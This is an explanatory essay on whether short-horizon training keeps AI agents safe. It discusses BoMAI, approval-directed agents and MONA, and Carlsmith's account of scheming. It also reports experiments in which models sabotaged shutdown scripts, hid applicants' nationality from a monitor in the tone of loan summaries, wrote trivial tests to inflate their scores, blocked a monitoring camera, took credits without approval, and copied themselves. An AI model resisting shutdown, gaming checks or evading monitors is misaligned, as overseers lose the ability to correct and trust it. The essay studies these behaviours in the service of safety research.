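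BoMAI also has to learn how its environment works. It starts with a huge collection of possible world models, each with a probability, and revises the probabilities with experience. At the start of each episode it picks the most probable model and plans using only that model. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions. BoMAI is more likely to request such an episode when it expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of a request tends to zero and that BoMAI earns at least as much reward in the long run as the mentor would.

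### When the reward becomes final

A model that predicts well can still make BoMAI dangerous. The operator gives the rewards, but the computer stores them in its memory, and someone could change the memory later. One model might treat BoMAI's reward as the number the operator types, while another treats it as the number the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have predicted every past reward correctly.

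The two models lead to different behaviour. Suppose honest work would earn 7 units out of 10, but BoMAI could trick the operator into starting a process after leaving the room. The process has a 90 per cent chance of setting all ten stored rewards to 1. The trick has no effect on the reward under the first model but is worth at least 9 units in expectation under the second. An agent that cares only about the present episode's reward could therefore still seek power over what happens afterwards if it is wrong about when that reward becomes final. Cohen and colleagues take this as a warning against inferring good behaviour from a causal diagram.

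Their remedy is to make the second kind of model improbable from the start. Each model is a program with two working memories, one with ℓ cells that it can use during an episode and one of unlimited size that it can use only between episodes. The model's initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a model with more cells starts out less probable. A model in which outside events affect the present reward needs extra cells to compute those events during the episode, whereas a model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens can compute them between episodes.

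If the dangerous model needs ten more cells than the harmless one, it starts out 1,024 times less probable at β = 1/2 and ten billion times less probable at β = 1/10, other things being equal. As long as both models predict equally well, experience doesn't change this ratio.

Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. They prove that, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0, BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onward. BoMAI is "asymptotically unambitious" in the sense that, in the long run, it expects no reward from gaining power over the outside world. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes this takes.

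### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that BoMAI's collection of models includes the true one. To ensure this, Cohen and colleagues let the collection cover every world that a computer could simulate. No one could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers of practical systems can borrow its features, but such a system would need its own proof.

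The proof also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the programs with above-median results and used the width of its widest layer as a rough measure of memory. The widths ranged from 8 units for a pendulum, whose state takes three numbers to describe, to 1,600 for a walking robot, whose state takes 24.

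This is weak support, because an easier version of the walking task also has 24 numbers but its network needed only 400 units, so memory depends on a task's difficulty as well as its size. The comparison also tests a looser claim than the proof requires, since none of the larger tasks simply adds an outside world to a smaller one. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing pairs of tasks that differ in this way next, and don't claim to have settled the matter. The assumption could fail because a model has to predict what the operator will type, which depends on what he knows and expects about the outside world. If the way to predict him that used the least memory were to simulate the outside world as well, the dangerous model might need little or no extra memory.

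The argument also requires the room to block communication with the outside world until the episode ends. If BoMAI could send a radio signal through the wall and receive an answer before then, gaining power outside the room would be useful to it again. Cohen and colleagues propose a room design to prevent this. They describe it as elaborate but within the budget of a nation or a large company. Their proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

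"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" offers only an informal argument for the time before BoMAI settles on benign models. According to this argument, BoMAI should learn early, perhaps in episodes that the mentor controls, that it gets no more reward once the door opens. It should learn this well before it understands the outside world, which it never observes directly, in enough detail to make elaborate plans there. That order seems plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but it is harder to assume for a system trained on much of the internet before it enters the room.

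Designers can't remove the risk just by choosing a tiny β, because the penalty on memory also lowers the initial probability of the true model, which needs some memory too. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how often BoMAI consults its mentor, and that limit is inversely proportional to this probability. A harsher penalty therefore raises the limit and weakens the guarantee that BoMAI learns quickly.

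Even an unambitious BoMAI might threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it high rewards. It would have no reason to cancel the threat, since it doesn't care what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues think this is not extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. This defence depends on the operator recognising the threat, and he might also carry out a harmful instruction that he mistook for good advice.

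BoMAI's definition also leaves open how an agent reasons when it may be in a simulation. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. One gives it 1 point and ends everything. The other takes 1 point from it and gives 10 points to the agent in the previous episode. A short-sighted agent should press the first, but it might press the second if it suspects that the earlier agent is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. The essay suggests that BoMAI might avoid such reasoning because it plans with a single model. A commenter objects that this doesn't help if the agent's most probable model is one in which it is in a simulation.

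### Approval in place of later rewards

BoMAI receives its reward before anyone can try its advice. An operator who asks for a cancer treatment must judge the proposal before leaving the room, years before a trial could show whether it works. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Any agent with a short horizon has this problem when the benefits of its work come late, because it ignores those benefits unless someone estimates them in advance and includes the estimate in its reward.

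Approval-directed agents have the shortest possible planning horizon. A supervisor rates each action by how good it seems overall, including its later effects, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected rating. The agent gives no weight to later ratings, so its discount factor is γ = 0. The training method MONA, for example, combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval of this kind.

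The earlier choice between working at once and spending three steps on better tools shows how a supervisor's approval can replace an agent's own foresight. An agent with γ = 0 that receives only the task's reward never builds the tools. Suppose a supervisor instead rates each action by the total reward that would follow if the agent chose well from then on, discounted at γ = 0.99. Starting to build is rated 194.1 and working one more step first is rated 193.1, so the agent builds even though it cares only about its next rating.

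With perfect ratings, the agent would make the same choices as a patient agent in every situation. But the supervisor has to do the planning, and in this case has to notice a difference of about half a per cent. If the supervisor can't foresee that the tools will be useful, the agent loses the benefit.

Perfect ratings of this kind also bring back the patient agent's instrumental goals. If disabling an off switch would increase the total reward, the supervisor's formula gives that action a high rating, and the agent disables the switch without caring about survival. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, a critic of short-sighted training, has pointed out that a supervisor who could give perfect approval could also provide perfect rewards. In the example, the supervisor can do this by subtracting from each rating 0.99 times the best rating available at the next step. This gives 0 for the first step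 of building and 1 for a step of work, which are the task's original rewards. On this argument, approval has no advantage in principle over ordinary rewards for an agent that plans ahead.

Defenders of approval-directed agents reply that a supervisor's mistakes do less harm than errors in a reward function. A patient agent searches for plans that score well, so a small error may make a takeover the highest-scoring plan. An approval-directed agent needs the supervisor to approve each step. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, and the supervisor has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the supervisor would approve all five about once in 100,000 attempts. But the mistakes may not be independent. Renting servers, opening a bank account and hiring a contractor all look harmless, and a supervisor who sees them one at a time might approve them all.

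The protection thus depends on how the supervisor rates actions. A supervisor who imagines an action's consequences before the agent takes it, and disapproves of grabs for power even when they would help the task, can get useful long-term work from the agent without giving it long-term aims. If the supervisor instead waits a year and rates the action by its results, the agent has much the same incentives as it would under a one-year reward, so it has reason to do whatever leads to good results after a year, including things the supervisor would have rejected in advance.

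The agent may also be able to influence the ratings. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the extreme example of an agent that alters its supervisor's brain chemistry to gain approval. This doesn't require a long horizon if the change takes effect before the supervisor decides. In a subtler case, which the essay adapts from Ngo, an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. The supervisor can't predict the novel's effect on other readers without reading it, but a supervisor who reads it may come to believe the propaganda and approve.

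The essay calls the usual remedy "decoupling", meaning the supervisor judges the action in a state of mind that the action hasn't affected. It argues that perfect decoupling is impossible, because the supervisor must learn something about the action to judge it, and anything he learns affects his state of mind. Designers can only choose how much to tell him. If they tell him little and he rejects whatever he doesn't understand, the agent can take only actions with immediate benefits that are easy to explain. That is safer, but it gives up much of the long-term value that approval was meant to restore.

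Another option is to reward the agent for doing what a person would have done, so that it gains nothing by persuading a reader. A short-sighted imitator also has no reason to give people simple plans now so that they will be easier to imitate later. But the agent is safe only if it imitates accurately. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people acquire paperclips, and turns the universe into paperclips. Accurate imitation also limits the agent's foresight to that of the person it imitates.

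Cohen and colleagues instead suggest ways to help the operator judge an agent's output. After BoMAI makes a proposal, the operator could begin a new episode and ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. In another version, two agents share the room and argue for opposite answers to a question, and both lose if the door opens early. An opponent makes it harder to win with a false argument, and the room keeps both agents from seeking outside power to settle the debate. The operator still has to recognise the better argument, and may have little to check it against when a plan's effects take decades.

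All these proposals depend on the agent actually maximising its next rating or its current episode's reward. Ngo's other main objection is that designers can't assume a trained agent will do this, because an agent trained on short-term feedback may still learn to think long-term.

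## Training experiments: does short-sighted training give short-sighted agents?

Training makes behaviour that scored well more likely, whatever the agent's reason for it. As in the earlier example of ten-minute episodes, we can't tell from the score alone whether an agent cares only about the episode or has longer-term aims.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes several goals an agent might learn if engineers reward it for every gold coin it collects. The agent might learn to pursue gold coins, as the engineers intended. It might learn to pursue anything made of gold, if coins were the only gold objects it met in training. It might learn to pursue the reward itself, in which case it would try to take over the scoring if it could. Or it might become what Carlsmith calls a schemer, an agent that has some other goal and collects coins as part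 of a plan to gain power later.

A goal such as "collect gold coins" also doesn't specify when the coins count. An agent that wants coins within the episode and one that wants coins at any time behave differently only when an action during the episode has effects after it. Suppose that in a ten-minute episode an agent can either collect ten coins or collect seven and spend the remaining time digging a mine that will yield 100 coins the next day. The agent that wants coins within the episode collects ten, while the other digs the mine and scores seven, so training makes digging less likely. Carlsmith expects training to penalise long-term goals whenever they lead an agent to sacrifice reward within the episode, and he thinks engineers could strengthen the effect by including more opportunities for that trade-off.

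This correction may stop working once the agent understands how its training works, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness. The agent can then foresee that the engineers' training process will change it if it digs. Digging now would gain it 97 coins overall. If collecting the ten coins instead gives it even a 1 per cent chance of keeping its goal and later digging 1,000 such mines, that chance is worth 1,000 coins in expectation. The agent therefore collects the ten coins and scores the same as an agent that cares only about the episode, so training has nothing to correct.

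Carlsmith personally estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance of scheming if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed, situationally aware model, somewhat better than human level, on varied, long, real-world tasks. He thinks training on shorter tasks might lower the risk. His main reason for concern is that a great many long-term goals would give an agent reason to behave well in training, while few other goals fit the reward closely enough. But he also says that scheming might not protect the agent's goal, because training could keep changing it even while the agent behaves well. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could lower the agent's score.

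Like Shavit, Carlsmith accepts that a short-sighted agent might still deceive people within its episode. He defines an episode as the period over which training pushes the agent to optimise, which may differ from what the engineers call an episode.

### Learners that cooperated with their later selves

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how this difference can arise even in very simple learners. The paper uses a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

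| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the reward at the current step by half a point and lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A learner with a discount factor of γ = 0 should defect. Cooperation is the warning sign in this test because it means the learner gives up reward now and benefits later.

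With ordinary training at γ = 0, the learners almost never came to prefer cooperating. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations now often learned to cooperate, although each learner still trained with γ = 0. The copying step compared learners by their latest rewards, which depended partly on their own earlier actions. As in the dispute over agents A and A′, selection among whole agents favoured those whose earlier actions had raised their later rewards.

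Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the copying step with an outer training procedure that maximised total reward over a set number of steps. Learners again cooperated, but only when that number was greater than one. So a longer timescale anywhere in the training process can be enough to produce cooperation.

The second experiment used no outer procedure. The researchers trained learners at γ = 0 with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates each action's value from past rewards. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The learner never sees its previous choice, so cooperating seems to earn about 0 if it has been cooperating for a while, and defecting seems to earn about −0.5 if it has been defecting for a while. The learner mistakenly credits its present action with a benefit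 that came from the previous one, which can produce far-sighted behaviour without a far-sighted objective.

A prediction task gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for the first number, the second would be zero in the next round and so easy to predict. A guess just above 0.5 raised the expected squared error for the first number from 1 to about 1.25. Ordinary training kept the guesses near zero, while population-based training often produced learners that guessed high despite the larger immediate error.

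The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between parallel copies of the environment, so a learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next. Context swapping brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent copying, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The remedy did not work well in a more complicated simulation of a news service. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click. Whenever it put an article at the top of the page, the user became more interested in that topic, and users who disliked the article became less likely to return. The network could therefore improve its accuracy by learning about its users or by making them more predictable. Population-based training produced accurate networks sooner, but it changed the users'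 interests and the mix of users faster. Some change would have happened under any training method, so the experiment shows only that population-based training increased it among networks with an accuracy above 60 per cent.

These experiments show that a developer can't determine an agent's effective horizon from the discount factor in the code. However, the learner in the cooperation game was a single adjustable number that couldn't plan or form a goal about the future, so its cooperation is evidence only about its behaviour, not its values.

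### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied how to make short-sighted training useful for tasks that take several steps. Their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), is a practical version of the approval-directed agent. An overseer rates how much each action will help with later steps, and training reinforces the action according to the task's immediate reward plus this rating. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a high reward at the end of an episode also reinforces the earlier actions that led to it.

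MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a strategy that its designers don't want and that needs at least two steps to earn that score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but no later ones. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. In all three environments they tested, ordinary training led to a multi-step exploit that MONA avoided.

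In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve programming problems. For each problem, it wrote ten tests and then the program. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of Gemini's tests that it passed.

Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial. When one problem asked for a program that removes consecutive duplicates from a list, the model repeatedly wrote tests that used an empty list, then wrote a program that always returns an empty list. Its measured score rose, but it did badly on thorough tests the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times.

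An invented example shows why the methods differ. The test score had a weight of 0.1 relative to the program score. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get full marks, and the model passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The total is then 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA reinforces the first step only according to the test score, which is 0.1 in both cases, so it favours neither kind of test. The good result therefore depended partly on the kind of tests the model tended to write before training.

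The starting model was also unusual. Because Gemini could already solve problems like these, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its performance. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

In the second environment, the model first summarised a loan application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then had to accept or reject the applicant based on the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time.

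After ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable summary, while an English teacher with the same figures got a doubtful one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The monitor gave almost no penalties, so it would not have alerted anyone.

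With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference. The model scored about as well as possible without that information, so it lacked the extra accuracy that ordinary training had gained by cheating. The researchers trained five models with each method.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 points for each step that doesn't push one in. The designers want it to push in only one box, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then score twice. At these rewards, the second box is worth nearly 100 extra steps.

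The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that solves the task as intended. A one-step agent trained with this approval pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent did worse. A somewhat longer horizon made up for the errors, and with one such horizon the agent still performed well without blocking the camera. But a designer who doesn't already know about the exploit may have trouble telling when the horizon is too long.

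A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent with a short horizon can also find a long exploit by accident if the first part scores well by itself. They therefore don't guarantee that short-sighted training rules out every exploit longer than the horizon, though they consider accidental discovery much less dangerous than a deliberate search.

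### When approval depends on results

MONA failed when the researchers based the approval on results. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the score for that decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the frozen copy then made decisions that scored well. The agent's training still covered only one step, but the approval now included the reward for the whole exploit.

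The same problem can arise indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan decision will turn out. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the summary and unknowingly reward the exploit. The researchers advise overseers to judge whether an action seems useful before seeing its consequences.

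An overseer's judgement is expensive, so developers would probably train another model to imitate it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the box-pushing environment. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended strategy, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to the exploit. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The table compares the best run with the earlier results for neural-network agents.

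| Training | Intended behaviour | Camera exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the experiment. The last row comes from a run of only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. That agent usually failed at the task. It could hardly push one box into a hole, so it had little opportunity to cheat by pushing in two. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Longer training might produce the intended behaviour or bring back the exploit.

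Like other approval-directed agents, a MONA agent misses useful actions when its overseer can't foresee their benefits. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would probably not have found it. A MONA agent can still do better than its supervisors, though. If the approval accurately estimates how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can pick the best next action in every situation.

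MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could have looked at its tests and written a program that lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues hope that overseers will notice such tricks more easily than multi-step ones. They did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025 because they considered those systems too weak, and their uses too low in stakes, to justify its drawbacks.

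### When a means becomes an end

A short horizon reduces an agent's interest in survival if survival is useful only for what it makes possible later. That reasoning does not apply if the agent values survival for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains how training could produce such an agent by mistake. Its first example is a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An AI assistant that sees only her choices can't tell whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and eats them for her health.

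Developers often train a reward function on people's choices between pieces of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people judge only what happens in each piece, but people also consider what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, with enough data the method learns the long-term value of each state and treats it as the state's immediate reward.

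They use a three-state example to show how harmful even a small confusion can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent waits at the foot of a ladder for about 100 steps on average before it can climb. It loses 1 point for a step on the ladder, and the next step takes it to a prize worth 100 points. Then it returns to the bottom and waits again. If it always goes for the prize, it averages about 0.97 points per step. Now suppose the learned reward function mistakenly gives 5 points for standing on the ladder, because the ladder leads to the prize. Under the learned reward, going for the prize averages about 1.03 points per step, while staying on the ladder earns 5. An agent that maximises its average learned reward therefore stays on the ladder forever, for a true reward of −1 point per step.

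Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent with a learned reward function had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the reward function gave it points for being there.

A perfectly myopic agent (γ = 0) avoids this mistake, but one that plans just two steps ahead can make it. Once on the ladder, the myopic agent compares 5 points for staying with 100 for the prize, and takes the prize. For the agent that plans two steps ahead, the best plan is to stay for one step and then take the prize, for a total of 105. With a rolling window, it makes the same plan again at each step and so never leaves.

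Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with the same structure, in which an agent avoids shutdown. People want the agent to switch itself off, but the learned reward function also rewards steps towards shutdown, so the agent may keep taking those steps without ever switching off. A perfectly myopic agent might again do better, since it would switch off as soon as this earned more reward than any other next step.

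A short horizon doesn't stop an agent from avoiding shutdown if the learned reward is for staying on. Suppose people prefer an assistant that keeps running to one that switches off, because they expect it to do 100 more useful tasks. If the reward function counts this expected benefit as an immediate reward, being on is worth 100 points more than being off at the next step. An agent with γ = 0 would then have a strong reason to avoid shutdown. This follows from Marklund and colleagues' result about learned rewards, although they study agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time and make no claim about short-sighted ones.

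MONA's approval is also an estimate of long-term value that training treats as a reward. As with the perfect ratings in the tool-building example, this doesn't harm performance as long as the agent optimises one step at a time. If the agent instead optimised the sum of these ratings over many steps, it could collect approval for promising starts and never finish the task.

An agent might also come to value a useful thing for its own sake even when the reward function is correct. Marklund and colleagues mention the common explanation that evolution gave people a desire for food because eating helped their ancestors reproduce. People get hungry without planning for descendants. If staying on helped an agent in every training episode, the agent might come to value staying on in a similar way. Carlsmith considers whether AI systems might value their own survival in this way, but he thinks this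 requires a more specific kind of goal than the usual argument for scheming does.

### From small experiments to general agents

None of these experiments gave an agent the chance to resist shutdown, gather resources or improve itself for later use. The closest case is the blocked camera, where the agent disabled part of the system monitoring it. The MONA results are good evidence that one-step training can stop an agent from learning a particular exploit that ordinary training teaches. They don't establish that it does the same for convergent goals in general, and the episodes in the language-model experiments had only two steps.

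Before this kind of training begins, a general-purpose language model has also learned from text about people who save, scheme and make long-term plans, and its developers may have trained it to have a certain character. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would add, so a model might still pursue a multi-step exploit because of its character. If a long-term aim never lowers the ratings of individual steps, one-step training creates no pressure to remove it.

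To measure a learned horizon more directly, researchers could train two groups of agents in the same environment, one on single steps and one on whole episodes. They could then offer both groups an unfamiliar choice between one coin now and five coins after the episode ends. If the agents trained on single steps reliably waited for the five coins, their horizon would clearly be longer than the one they were trained on. Taking the one coin would be fairly good evidence that a simple learner is short-sighted, but weaker evidence for a model that understands its training, since such a model might take the coin to hide a long-term goal.

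Carlsmith suggests "honest tests", which give a model a real reason to reveal what it wants. For example, researchers could put it in an episode where dishonesty earns a high reward and show it convincing evidence of this. A model that cares only about the episode's reward should then be dishonest, since it loses nothing by revealing itself. A schemer might still behave well, because it could lose far more by being found out than it would gain from one episode's reward. Good behaviour in such a test could therefore come from a model that doesn't care about reward or from one with very long-term plans.

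## Tests of language-model agents on short tasks

A language-model agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, that let it act on a computer. In several recent tests, agents had tasks that lasted only minutes, and some still disabled a shutdown script or took resources without permission. These results are consistent with the argument about short horizons, since even Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay on until it delivers the coffee. They would count against the argument if the agents were protecting something beyond the task. To find out whether they were, we need to know what the agent in each test stood to gain from its actions, and when.

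### A shutdown in the middle of a maths quiz

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down. Palisade reported in its 2025 post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of its first 100 runs. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never did. When Palisade told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the mechanism.

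Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that shut down couldn't finish its problems. Palisade then tried four clearer wordings. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47 per cent of tests when instructed to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Palisade's later study of thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the instruction made clear that shutdown mattered more than the current task, but in only 2 per cent when it gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

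*The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes Palisade Research's finding that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. In February 2026, Palisade also reported shutdown resistance in a robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes a study of the same kind of quiz by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In this version, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, and the third problem came with a notice that asking for the next one would shut the machine down. The team counted any response except asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only looked at some files first.

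Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed shutdown in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when it was warned that it must allow it. It allowed shutdown in every run when the instructions gave shutdown priority and told it to keep asking for problems, even when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Both sets of instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

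In another version of the quiz, the researchers used the original instructions but asked the model to shut down only after it had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. An agent that wants only to finish the quiz loses nothing by shutting down then, so a horizon that ends with the task is enough to explain the behaviour. The result is weaker evidence against a longer horizon, because a program that exists in many copies may lose little when one of them stops, as Bostrom noted, and a far-sighted model might know that its developer will run it again.

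### Shortcuts in office work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour with seven tasks, each of which had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a team's cloud services from running out of credits and could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, it could disable controls that were about to end a training run or shut down the computer it was using, get computing time through another account, override a maintenance stop, or leave hidden notes for future sessions. In the last task, it could transfer money into a restricted reserve so that an audit would pass. The researchers counted all these shortcuts as instrumental behaviour, though only some correspond to standard convergent goals.

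Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. No other model exceeded 6.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. A later review of the 86 runs confirmed a shortcut in 83.

Each condition had 210 runs. The paper gives the counts in the first and last rows below, and the others are calculated from the total and the differences it reports.

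| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

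When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, about 2 per cent. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect on how often agents took the shortcut, and they almost never took it when it was useless. The agents therefore seem to have taken shortcuts mainly to finish their tasks. Describing success as critical made no measurable difference, although a small effect would be hard to detect with so few cases.

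In a follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated three of the tasks with the official procedure blocked and took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. That fell to 4 of 18 with each of three separate changes: a reminder to report problems, a clear statement of the rule in the prompt, and an option to finish by reporting that the agent was stuck. The last option removed much of the agents' reason to cheat, and 14 runs with it ended in an accepted report.

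A run could last at most 160 messages and 30 minutes of working time, but the tasks described events further in the future. In the cloud-credits task, the forecast warned of disruption within six hours, while an official extension would take 72 hours to process. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team. An agent concerned about the next six hours would do this, and so would one that only wanted to record a success before the run ended.

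The amount an agent takes could indicate that it is planning further ahead. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash ended with 580 credits to cover a projected shortfall of 80. The excess might have been a reserve for later or a margin for error.

Hidden notes are the clearest case of a shortcut whose benefit comes later, since they help only in future sessions. Four tasks, including the one that allowed hidden notes, produced only 13 of the 86 cases in 960 runs, while the other three produced 73 in 720 runs. The agents thus showed little tendency to prepare for later sessions. More notes would not have proved that the agents had long-term goals of their own, because the task asked them to provide continuity for the next shift.

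### Requests to stop at different points

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in many more situations. They inserted a request to stop into records of partly completed software tasks and noted how the model responded. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator. They used 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions with real developers. With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions for it, this came to 63,000 tests.

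The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in all three settings. Some failures were mild. In 18.5 per cent of the failures in the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

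The ten positions roughly test whether the amount of remaining work matters. An agent that is rewarded for every hour of work should resist less as the end approaches. But if only finishing the task counts, as with fetching coffee, the agent can have more reason to resist near the end.

On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the conversation to 1.2 per cent in the last. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. Agents also claimed more often that they had nearly finished, which is consistent with a task whose value all comes at the end. On Terminal-Bench, the non-compliance rate peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. Qwen's rate there dropped from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious. In the developers' sessions, the rate stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent.

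These positions show how far the conversation had progressed, not elapsed time or how much work the agent had completed, so they are a poor substitute for a measured horizon. The tests also recorded only how the agent responded to a request that had already arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant.

### Copying itself to another computer

Shavit thought a one-day agent might still use strategies such as making hidden copies of itself. In 2026, Palisade tested whether current models can copy themselves. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the researchers instructed several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4, to copy themselves to another computer in a controlled network. Some succeeded, and in some runs the model created a sub-agent to do the copying.

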